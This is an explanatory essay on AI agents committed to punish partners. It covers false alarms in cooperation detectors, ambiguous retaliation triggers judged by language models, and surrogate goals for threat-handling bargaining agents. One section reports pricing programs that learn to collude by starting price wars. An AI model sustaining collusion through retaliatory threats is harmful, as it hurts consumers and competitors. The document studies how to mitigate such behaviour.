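### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see what its partner does. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) presents a simpler agent for games where this isn't possible. The consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its total reward so far is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below.

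In the main test game, Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear at random on each side and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth one point and a mature fish is worth three, so cooperating means letting the young fish go. An agent that catches few mature fish may have a greedy partner, or it may just be unlucky.

To set the threshold, the agent simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. It takes a low percentile of the cooperative totals and moves it slightly towards the average total against a defector. In one example the percentile was the 10th and the shift was 5%. If the simulations match real play, a cooperative partner would have a slightly less than 10% chance of being below the threshold at any given moment, and a higher chance of falling below it at least once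 during a game.

Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that these two settings trade off false positives against false negatives. They plot sample games in which rewards from cooperative partners mostly stay above the threshold, but they do not give a false-positive rate. In 22 test matches, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

They also prove that, in the long run, an agent of this kind stops punishing a partner who always cooperates, because good and bad luck average out. This is an advantage over grim trigger, but the result holds only if average rewards settle at the rate the agent expects. Suppose an agent earns 10 points a day when both cooperate, 4 when only its partner defects and 12 when only it defects. With a threshold a quarter of the way from 10 to 4, it punishes when its average falls below 8.5. If disease then kills a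 fifth of the fish, mutual cooperation yields only 8 points a day. Defecting by taking the partner's young fish yields 9.6, so the agent will defect on about 31% of days to keep its average at 8.5, for as long as the partner keeps cooperating.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards when an unknown condition affects both equally. Disease would then cause no alarm, but each agent would need to know the other's catch, which it can't see in Fishery.

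A partner can shorten its punishment by giving the agent extra reward, a move called "giving flowers to apologize". A partner punished for bad luck would therefore have to compensate the agent for something the partner did not do.

Both kinds of agent also played the Pong Player's Dilemma. In a risky version, a player who conceded a point lost 20 points with probability 0.1, instead of losing two points every time. The average loss is the same, but luck matters much more. The table shows each agent's score against another of its kind, and how much better a partner did by cooperating with it than by defecting.

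| Agent | Own kind, standard | Own kind, risky | Partner's benefit from cooperating, standard | Partner's benefit from cooperating, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0 | −0.7 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | −5.8 | −18.4 | −22.6 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −3.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| CCC | 0 | −0.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |

Two amTFT agents lost 1.6 points in the standard game, although neither tried to exploit the other and two unconditional cooperators lost nothing. False alarms and the punishment that followed are the most likely cause, though Peysakhovich and Lerer do not break the loss down. The loss is 27% of what two selfish agents lose. In the risky version it is 57%, perhaps because simulated continuations vary more there and make the estimated gains less accurate. Scores in the risky game are also noisier, so the second figure is less certain.

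The CCC agents had almost no such losses, but they failed to deter defection in the risky game. Over 1,000 time steps, a partner did 5.7 points better by defecting than by cooperating. An agent that has conceded ten points in this game still has a 35% chance of having lost nothing.

The opposite error is also possible, since the agent may lose 20 points when its partner scores once by accident, as many as it would lose from ten deliberate goals in the standard game. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test this, but they argue from another game that their agent can punish bad luck. In that game, one player divides money by choosing between a fair die, which usually gives an equal split, and an unfair die, which usually doesn't. A CCC agent would treat its partner as a defector after any unequal split, even if the partner chose the fair die. If the fair die produces an unequal split one time in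 six, F is one in six. Reading the result more accurately would not lower F, because the agent already reads the result correctly and makes an intent error. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which people also judged partners largely by the outcome.

### When a whole group acts on one detector

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a detector to direct a group's punishment. The detector classifies each agent as compliant or defective. The compliant agents then train on their own reward minus B times the average reward of the agents flagged as defective. A larger B, the boycotting ratio, makes compliant agents more willing to give up apples so that a defector doesn't get them.

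In the first experiment, five agents collected apples on a grid. The regulation allowed an agent to take at most three at a time, but one agent took up to five. A simple rule could identify the offender without error. In the second experiment, all agents had to train on a reward that discouraged repeated collecting, but one strong agent did not. Since nobody could inspect the agent's training, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise the violation from the sequence of rewards.

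| Boycotting ratio | Defector's apples, first experiment | Compliant agents' average, first experiment | Defector's apples, second experiment | Compliant agents' average, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063 | 976 | 1,110 | 796 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 | 1,045 | 791 |
| 1.0 | 892 | 950 | 969 | 778 |
| 1.5 | 872 | 949 | 870 | 762 |
| 2.0 | 818 | 910 | 860 | 703 |

The defector would have collected 985 apples in the first experiment and 887 in the second if it had complied. The boycott therefore made defection unprofitable at ratios of 1.0 and above in the first experiment and 1.5 and above in the second. It also reduced the number of apples the compliant agents collected by up to 12%.

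Sun and colleagues measured the trained detector's accuracy on 2,000 test sequences, about half of them from defective agents. Accuracy was high and improved with longer sequences. But accuracy combines false alarms with missed defectors, and accuracy on a test set that is half defectors is a poor guide to precision in a group where one agent in five is defective. The defector in the game was stronger than the other agents. If the detector's training examples came from such agents, it may partly have learned to recognise strength, and it would then tend to flag a strong agent that obeyed the rule.

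The researchers do not establish how detection errors would affect the boycott, but a third experiment allows a rough estimate. Eight of ten agents always complied, and the researchers varied what the other two did. If both complied, each collected 728 apples. An agent that defected alone collected 935 without a boycott and 481 with one. Defecting therefore gains an agent 207 apples (G), and the boycott takes away 454 (L). By the earlier condition (T − F)L ≥ G, the boycott deters defection only if T exceeds F by at least 207/454, or about 0.46.

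The estimate assumes that a boycott harms an innocent agent as much as a guilty one. If so, a compliant agent that the detector wrongly flagged would collect about 274 apples instead of 728. In the first experiment, an agent counted as defective if it had ever taken too many apples, so nothing it did later could change that classification.

### Punishing whatever does harm

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no labelled examples of defection. Each agent trains a network to assign a probability to each of a partner's possible actions, with higher probabilities for actions it predicts would hurt the agent's own reward more. If there are four possible actions, the agent treats any with a probability above one quarter as a defection. It then gives up a little of its own reward to fine the partner in proportion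 to that probability.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on Coins and three other games. In one, agents can clear snow for everyone's benefit or leave the work to others. In another, they can hunt a stag together or a hare alone. The last has twelve agents, some of which can collect forbidden berries that permanently reduce the value of the rest. The table shows the group's total reward, excluding fines, with the trained detector and with a randomly initialised network instead.

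| Game | Trained detector | Random detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Berry foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

A random detector should flag defection and cooperation about equally often, making T and F roughly equal, so its fines should not deter defection. The results fit this prediction. The totals exclude fines, so the losses come from agents that never learned to cooperate.

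One of the rival methods in the study gave agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group's norms, and it failed in a different way. In Coins, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues also come closest to measuring false alarms directly. They plotted how often their agent punished a partner that always cooperated, and found that the agent seldom did so. The test covered two simple games in which cooperation and defection are clearly different.

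The detector could raise false alarms when a partner's options differ only slightly, because it compares actions only with each other. Suppose one of a partner's two options leaves the agent with 10 points and the other with 9.9. A fully trained network would give the slightly worse option a probability above one half, so the agent would call it a defection. The agent would also impose the full fine, because the fine depends on how an action compares with the most harmful one available. In a modified game, a partner who contributed a fifth of its money received 70% of the fine for contributing nothing. Under the same formula, it would have received the full fine if it had been unable to contribute less.

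The agent's rule for giving up limits some of this damage. The agent divides the game into periods and punishes less often if a partner's apparent defections don't become rarer. A partner repeatedly flagged for a harmless habit may see no reason to change. If its flags stay equally frequent, the formula lowers the chance that the agent acts on a flag to one half in period 3 and one tenth by period 11 (counting from zero). Flags that occur less often than a set tolerance don't count toward giving up, so the agent continues to punish rare false alarms every time.

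An operator could commit to such a rule in advance, but a real defector could wait until the agent gives up. Agents trained together did almost as well without the rule, because they learned to avoid punishment. The rule helped when partners kept defecting, because it reduced the number of useless fines.

The detector network also stops learning before the agents learn how to play. Training then changes how the agents play, which shifts the detector's inputs away from the data it was trained on.

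### Different standards of fairness

All these agents need a definition of cooperation. For amTFT and CCC agents, cooperation means maximising the sum of both players' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this a natural focal point in symmetric games, but note that people care about inequality and social norms too. They also assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other.

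*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies agents with different standards of fairness. Each agent can see the other's cooperation as defection and punish it.

Suppose two fishing agents, A and B, must keep their combined catch to 12 fish a day to preserve the stock. A's standard is the largest total profit. A's boat uses less fuel, so this standard gives A eight fish and B four. B's standard is an equal split, six each. Both could catch more, but A stops at eight and B stops at six, for a total of 14.

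A and B each judge, by their own standard, that the other gains two fish a day by defecting. If both keep a running total as amTFT does, with a threshold of ten fish, each total reaches 12 on the sixth day and the agents start punishing each other. When they resume cooperation, the same thing happens again.

A more accurate detector would not help, because each agent already knows exactly how many fish the other took. Removing all noise from their estimates would only make them start punishing on exactly the sixth day. As with the security scan in the earlier example, the category itself doesn't determine whether the act falls under it.

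The agents could agree on a standard before either commits to punish. If they can't, each could tolerate any catch that some reasonable standard allows. But if both do that here, they will keep taking 14 fish a day and deplete the stock. Tolerance also gives each agent a reason to adopt whichever standard allows it the largest catch.

### Proofs that assume an accurate detector

Tang and colleagues prove that their agents learn to cooperate in a game where five players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The pool triples and is split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of her own unit and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

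In the proof, only players who do not contribute pay fines, which amounts to assuming T = 1 and F = 0. With an imperfect detector, the expected fine for not contributing exceeds the expected fine for contributing by 4(T − F)δ, so δ must exceed 0.1/(T − F). With T = 0.9 and F = 0.4, the minimum fine doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and a player who always contributes pays an average of 0.32 per round in undeserved fines.

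Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, aim to prevent retaliation because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by starting a price war whenever a competitor undercuts them. Their method reduces a program's training reward if it behaves differently after a competitor defects than after one cooperates. The method therefore needs a detector to distinguish defection from cooperation, and they state their assumption about that detector openly.

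The paper assumes that at least 1 − α of the actions flagged as defections really are defections, which is a minimum precision, and that at least the same share of actions classed as cooperation really are cooperation. It proves that any policy able to sustain collusion by threats must respond differently to defection and cooperation by at least some amount ε. Detector errors can obscure up to 2α of this difference, so the proof requires α to be less than ε/2.

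That requirement can be strict. In their experiments, a unit of profit in the next round is worth 0.95 of a unit now. Suppose a price war costs the defector total discounted profit equal to the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs in one round. Then ε is 0.05 and precision must be above 97.5%. If one action in 100 is a defection and the detector catches them all, F must be below about one in 3,900.

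The detector in their experiments is much cruder. It flags any price below the median of recent prices, and a further check discards some of the false alarms. If prices vary when nobody is defecting, nearly half of these harmless prices could fall below the median. Another detector they describe flags periods in which a firm did unusually well compared with its competitors, and it would flag some periods even if no firm ever defected.

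The method nevertheless worked. In one pricing game, two firms' collusion score fell from 0.88 to below 0.01, on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is full collusion. This does not show that the detector was precise, because a false alarm here only affects a penalty during training, and a program can learn from many noisy penalties. An agent committed to retaliate acts on each alarm separately and can harm someone each time.

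### Language models after an injected defection

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that had no special training in punishment. Google's Gemini Pro was given the rules of a game in which two producers each choose a quantity every round and earn 15 points per unit, minus the total quantity produced. Self-interested producers would make 5 units each and earn 25 points apiece. They would earn about 28 apiece if they each made 3.75 units.

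By round 5, the two agents were each producing 3.75 units. In round 6, the program running the game set one agent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable quantity for exploiting a cooperative partner. The other agent retaliated by producing 5 units. In round 7, the program set the first agent's quantity to 2.5, which Yao and colleagues call an apology, although it involved no words. The other agent went back to 3.75.

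The most profitable reply to 5.625 units is about 4.7. The agent retaliated by producing 5, which reduced its profit by only 0.1 points. Simple self-interest would therefore have led to nearly the same response.

Yao and colleagues did not test false alarms, but a small change to their experiment would produce one. If the program overrode the other producer's choice of 3.75 units, the agent would punish that producer for an output it did not choose, much as Harvard subjects punished partners whose moves the computer had reversed.

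By apologising, the other producer earned about six points less than it would have by continuing to cooperate. A producer that had done nothing wrong would have no reason to accept that loss and would probably continue at 3.75 units. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would have responded to that. Yao and colleagues fitted a formula to the agents' behaviour that implies punishment would fade without an apology, but they derived it partly from the models' own written reasoning and say their results depend on the prompt and the model.

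Unlike committed agents, these agents also reconsider. They stopped cooperating near the end of the game, and they had no reason to punish in the last round because there was no later round in which they could benefit from it.

In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource, with instructions to punish a partner who exploited them. One agent cut its bid to 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. A rule that treated any higher bid as exploitation would have raised a false alarm, because the partner had lowered its own bid from 0.5 and had not yet seen the offer to go lower. The agent noticed both facts, calculated that its profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.57, and kept its bid at 0.1. The prompt did not define exploitation, so the decision to punish depended on how the model interpreted the word.

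## Triggers written in ordinary language

Any trigger written in ordinary language can be ambiguous, as the word "exploited" was in the bidding game. Two people may agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the trigger covers it, and a committed agent then has to act on one of the readings.

### A bet on the word "suit"

Polymarket is a website where people bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions. A "Yes" share pays a dollar if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents means traders put the chance at about 20%.

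In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, known for his military-style clothes, why he was not wearing a suit. Zelenskyy replied that he would wear a *kostyum* after the war. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, a community account of the affair, the Ukrainian word can mean a business suit, a uniform or a coordinated outfit.

Polymarket opened a market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June, and later a second one on whether he would do so before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules of the second. The answer would be "Yes" if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025". The rules required the images to be authentic and the decision to be based on "a consensus of credible reporting", but they did not define a suit.

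On 24 June, Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says they appeared to be cut from the same fabric but were less traditional in shape than classic Western tailoring. Everyone could see the photographs, so the argument was about what the word "suit" meant.

Polymarket leaves such arguments to UMA, a system in which owners of a cryptocurrency token vote on the answer. Each voter's power depends on how many tokens she has staked. A user proposes an outcome and puts up money to back it, and others can challenge the proposal over several rounds. Bankless (2025) describes how challengers contested a "Yes" and proposed "No", which other users then challenged. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes. In the first two, voters could leave the question open by answering "not yet".

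| Dispute | Yes | No | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | – | 92.74% |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 0.24% | 93.76% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 93.25% | 1.30% |

The market closed as "No" on 8 July. Trading volume had reached $242 million by then, and 404 Media wrote a few hours before the final decision that more than $160 million depended on it. Volume counts every trade, including repeated sales of the same share, so the final payout was probably smaller than either figure.

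Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that Zelenskyy had met the condition if credible reporting was the test, because several news organisations had called his outfit a suit. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* names the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post. Traders on the other side said the outfit was not formal enough. They also had a precedent. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

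Both arguments are reasonable, partly because the rules named the press as the source but also left unclear whether journalists were supposed to establish what Zelenskyy wore or decide what to call it.

Some of the losers accused large token holders of rigging the vote. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told Craig, a reporter for DL News, that voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules because they benefit from the system's long-run health. We can't tell from the size of the majority whether the vote was rigged, since a few large holders could account for much of it. Craig also lists similar earlier disputes. In one, a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States paid out as "Yes" although the two countries had no official agreement.

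In the suit market, a large payment depended on the meaning of one ordinary word, and nobody could reverse the payment after the final vote. The market involved no retaliation and no learned detector, however, and the voters had two weeks and three rounds of argument to settle on a reading, far more than an automated agent would normally get.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and gaps

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. A tailor could turn a business suit into a field jacket through a hundred small alterations, and no single alteration would be the one that stopped it being a suit. More information about the jacket would not help to identify one.

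*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) defines a word as ambiguous if it can reasonably have more than one meaning, and gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. *Kostyum* is ambiguous in this sense, and a speaker could clarify it by saying which meaning he intended.

A gap is a case that nobody foresaw when writing the condition. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions a well-known legal puzzle about whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle in everyday speech, but whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of ordinary traffic. The security scan discussed earlier, which fitted neither "customer" nor "intruder", is also a gap.

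All three can occur in a short commitment. Suppose two shipping companies, A and B, use the same port, and A's operator has committed an agent to "retaliate if the other party interferes with our operations". The agent has complete logs and knows what B did and why. "Interferes" could mean that B hinders A's work, or that B meddles in A's affairs without permission.

| What B does | Hinders A? | Meddles without permission? | Main difficulty |
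|---|---|---|---|
| B's software sends so many booking requests that A's requests take two seconds instead of one | Slightly | No | Vagueness |
| B outbids A for the last free berth, and A's ship waits a day | Yes | No | Ambiguity |
| B's software cancels a duplicate booking by A that would have sent two ships to one berth | No | Yes | Gap |
| B switches off its own weather feed for ten minutes of repairs, although A relies on it too | Yes | No | All three |

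An agent that reads "interferes" as "hinders" might retaliate against everything except the cancelled booking, while one that reads it as "meddles" would retaliate only against that. The weather feed is the hardest of the four events to judge, because it is unclear whether ten minutes is long enough to matter, whether withdrawing a service is interference, and whether the operator knew that A used B's feed.

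The operator can deal with some of this beforehand by specifying how large a slowdown counts and defining "interferes" to exclude ordinary competition. She can't do the same for cases she hasn't thought of. She can only decide in advance what the agent should do when a case looks unlike anything she had in mind, and hope the agent recognises such a case.

If the agent punishes B for outbidding A, it has picked one meaning of "interferes", though the operator may never have chosen one. This is neither an event error nor an intent error.

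### How steady a language model's reading is

An operator might let a language model choose how to interpret the trigger, since it can at least read the entire commitment and log. No study in this field has tested triggers for retaliation, but judges and legal scholars have tested models on contracts and statutes, where the outcome of a dispute often depends on the meaning of a single word.

Much of this work responds to Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of disputed terms in 2024. One case turned on whether a robber who held a cashier at gunpoint had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots about the phrase ten times each, and as Scher recounts, the answers consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. The court, with Newsom agreeing, held that pointing the gun was enough. Three models can therefore agree on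 a reading that differs from the court's.

Answers to the same question can also vary. In Newsom's other case, an insurer covered a contractor's "landscaping", and the contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether that was landscaping. It answered yes 68 times. It answered 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could be under certain conditions. When Lee and Egbert told the chatbot that its answer was wrong and asked again, it gave a different answer.

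If a model classifies a borderline event as interference in one reading out of five, an agent that asks once about each of ten such events has an 89% chance of retaliating at least once. Taking the majority of eleven readings would cut the chance for each event from 20% to about 1%. But if the model called the event interference in four readings out of five, the same vote would make retaliation almost certain. Repetition makes the answer more consistent, but no more likely to be the one the operator wanted.

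Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested rewording more systematically in *Prompting from the bench*. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in each of 138 short insurance disputes, phrasing the question in nine ways. Some versions made only trivial changes, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or added a "not" to it.

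Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers did not depend on the dispute. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by more than 40 percentage points.

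These figures somewhat understate how well the models would do in practice. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that people also find hard. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even after Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

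Jonathan Choi reached a similar result by a different method. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that various models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. The paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so some of the variation in the answers may reflect real differences in meaning.

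Most of the models in these studies are now old or small. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and others found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still did not match people's very well. Sensitivity to rewording may therefore be a shrinking problem. An operator who fixes the question in advance also prevents anyone from trying phrasings until one gives the desired answer, but every retaliation then depends on the phrasing she happened to pick.

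### Disagreement with people, and among them

A model could always give the same answer and still give one that few people would accept. Purushothama and colleagues compared their results with the judgements of more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 came closest. Its probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, using the best cut-off the researchers could choose after seeing the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%.

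In one insurance dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the claim. An agent that read a retaliation trigger this way would be confident the trigger had been met in a case where most people would tell it to do nothing.

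Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes from decided American cases and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions. Judges, lawyers and laypeople also disagreed with one another, and he concludes that models can track the public's view at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that his figures fit theirs but think a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. They differ mainly in what they compare the model with. If the alternative is a judge, who also misreads the public, an error rate of one in five may be acceptable. But a committed agent can often do nothing until somebody clarifies the wording, and the same error rate looks much worse compared with waiting.

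Waiting for clarification works only if the agent notices that the wording is unclear. Scher tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text was ambiguous in eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its answer differed from the court's in four. The sample is so small that it is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The court's answers are also an uncertain standard, because judges disagree about what is clear. Scher quotes Supreme Court justice Elena Kagan as saying that some people find things clear where others still see many question marks, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has written that judges differ in how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous.

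Models may also weigh things differently from human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that researchers had earlier run on professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for a party did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Changing the prompt failed to make the model decide more like a judge. If a detector treats its own earlier verdicts as precedent, one mistaken reading of "interferes" could determine all the later ones, much as the ruling in May strengthened the case for "No" in July. This is an extrapolation that Posner and Saran did not test.

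### Filling gaps in real contracts

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from filling gaps in contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (*Generative Gap Filling*, 2026) took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers. Laypeople chose correctly 55% of the time and experienced lawyers 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. On 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, the same models averaged 87%.

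Knowing what such contracts usually contain helped the models a lot, but they also used the text. Given only the contract's title, they chose correctly 68% of the time. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the rest of each contract to favour the other party, the models picked the original answer in only 60% of cases, as one would expect if they were using the text. They were almost always right when the hidden clause was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

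That last figure matters for anyone who writes an unusual commitment. If A's operator wanted "interferes" to cover outbidding, which few companies would punish, a model would probably use the more common meaning and exclude it. If she wanted to tolerate something that most companies would treat as hostile, the same tendency would produce false alarms.

A model can also correctly decide that a clause applies but get the consequence wrong. In one of the three contracts, a manufacturer had produced 110,000 extra bottles because a drinks company forecast that it would need them, but the company then refused to take them. In 84 runs, the models concluded that the hidden clause required the drinks company to pay. When then asked for the price, they gave the wrong answer in all 84. Nearly all of these answers were the ordinary contract price, which appeared elsewhere in the document. People did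 much better on that question. An agent that made this kind of error would correctly recognise a provocation but apply a punishment nobody had agreed on.

Arbel and Hoffman could check the answers because the parties had written the missing clause, but when a contract has a true gap, the parties never wrote one. They argue that models can probably predict many terms that parties would have written had they thought of them, and suggest that courts treat these predictions as evidence that either side can contest. A committed agent, however, punishes B before B can contest anything.

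### Precise conditions and what they leave out

An operator can avoid much of this trouble by writing conditions that anyone can check. A's operator might replace "interferes with our operations" with a rule that the agent retaliates if B cancels one of A's bookings without permission or makes A's booking system unavailable for more than ten minutes in a day. Both companies can look at the logs and get the same answer. The ten-minute limit works like a classifier's threshold, except that B can read it too.

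Of the four events in the table, the slow requests, the lost berth and the weather feed would not trigger retaliation under the new wording. B can bid for berths without worrying about retaliation, whereas it might have stopped bidding under the vaguer wording. But the agent would still retaliate over the cancelled duplicate, because B did cancel a booking without permission. There is no longer any doubt that this event counts as a trigger, but retaliating over it is no more sensible than before.

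The operator could add an exception for duplicates, then another for emergencies, then a limit on the emergency exception. Each addition makes the rule harder to apply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on insurance rules whose exceptions have exceptions. GPT-5.3 decided 7 of 11 scenarios correctly, and GPT-5.4 decided all 11 correctly. Newer models may be able to apply such rules, though with only 11 scenarios, GPT-5.4's true accuracy could be as low as about 74%. For rules this regular, ordinary program code would be safer than any language model, provided the logs record everything the rule mentions.

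A precise rule can also miss the provocations it was written for. B could disable A's booking system for just under ten minutes every day, or about 60 hours a year, without triggering the commitment. It could also pay the port's tugboat crews to serve A last, which the wording doesn't cover. A rival who wants to do harm will go right up to the limit. Lowering the limit to one minute would reduce the possible downtime to about six hours a year, but then a brief technical fault on B's side could set off a retaliation.

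A small version of this trade-off arose on Polymarket. Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?* lists a later market whose title added a tie to the suit. Anyone can check a photograph for a tie, but under that title an ordinary business suit with an open collar would not count.

How narrow the wording should be depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do and how easily the rival can get around the condition. If the response is severe and irreversible, the operator has good reason to accept the allowance that narrow wording gives B. If the response is mild, such as a small fee that A can refund, a broad condition does less harm when the agent misreads it and leaves B fewer ways around it. The operator can also combine the two, with an automatic response to a short list of checkable acts and human review of anything else that looks like interference. B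 would then still face some risk for acts outside the list, though a smaller one, since the reviewer might let them pass.

Arbel and Hoffman propose another remedy for contracts, a "Choice of Model" clause, in which the parties name the model that will fill any gaps. A and B could likewise name a model to interpret "interferes". Before making a repair, B could describe it to that model and find out whether the agent would treat it as a provocation, which would prevent many false alarms between companies that mean well. But a hostile B could use the same model to search for the most damaging act that the model would still classify as harmless.

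## Language models asked to recognise threats

An operator who wants an agent to resist blackmail might commit it to retaliate against "threats". One experiment comes close to testing whether a language model can recognise a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reactions to messages with real threats, harmless threats or no threat. The models could only give in to a demand or ignore it, not retaliate, but that choice also depends on telling threats from non-threats.

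### Surrogate goals

The experiment tests an idea for making threats less destructive. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice keeps her word, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers. Bob could instead instruct his agent beforehand to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and have the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she still loses $100, but Bob loses nothing.

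Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, which Bob gives his agent only to draw threats away from the things he cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal would hardly ever affect the agent's other decisions. Alternatively, the agent could care about the sphere only when somebody threatens to make one, but it would then need to detect threats. Baumann suggested that learning to detect them reliably might be a critical problem in its own right.

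Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burning, and the agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in less often when she threatened to burn money, she would go back to the adverts. Even with equal treatment, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a version that gives her one. The agent might, for example, take the burning of $100 as seriously as $101 spent on adverts.

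The same idea could limit the damage from false alarms. If a committed agent had promised to answer provocations by burning its own money, a false alarm would cost it the money and leave the innocent party unharmed. The promise would deter only rivals who had adopted the matching surrogate goal, and Oesterheld and colleagues did not test this use of the idea.

### The scenarios and the methods

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory and threatens to spread damaging rumours about his business if he refuses. In a second version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. An agent with the surrogate goal should respond to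 the first two versions in the same way and ignore the third.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each version to estimate how often a model gave in. If a model gives in half the time to both kinds of threat, the frequencies observed in so few samples will still typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance (the square root of 2 × 0.25/20). The researchers therefore subtracted the squared difference expected from chance, which is why some of their estimates of the squared difference are negative.

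The tests also included 1,216 scenarios without threats, to check that the surrogate goal did not affect other decisions. In these, real banknotes might burn and the model could choose to save them. In 950 the fire would be an accident, and in 266 somebody planned to burn the money, often as performance art. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in the sense of danger, as when a bush fire threatens a house with money inside.

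The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave labelled examples of threats and non-threats. A second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. They paired each surrogate threat with a response to the corresponding real threat, so the model would learn to treat the two alike.

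The last method split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. Detection: the model decides whether the text contains a threat by somebody to burn their own money.
2. Translation: if it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener would spend the same amount on a real threat.
3. Response: the model decides whether to give in to the translated threat, or answers the original text if it detected no surrogate threat.

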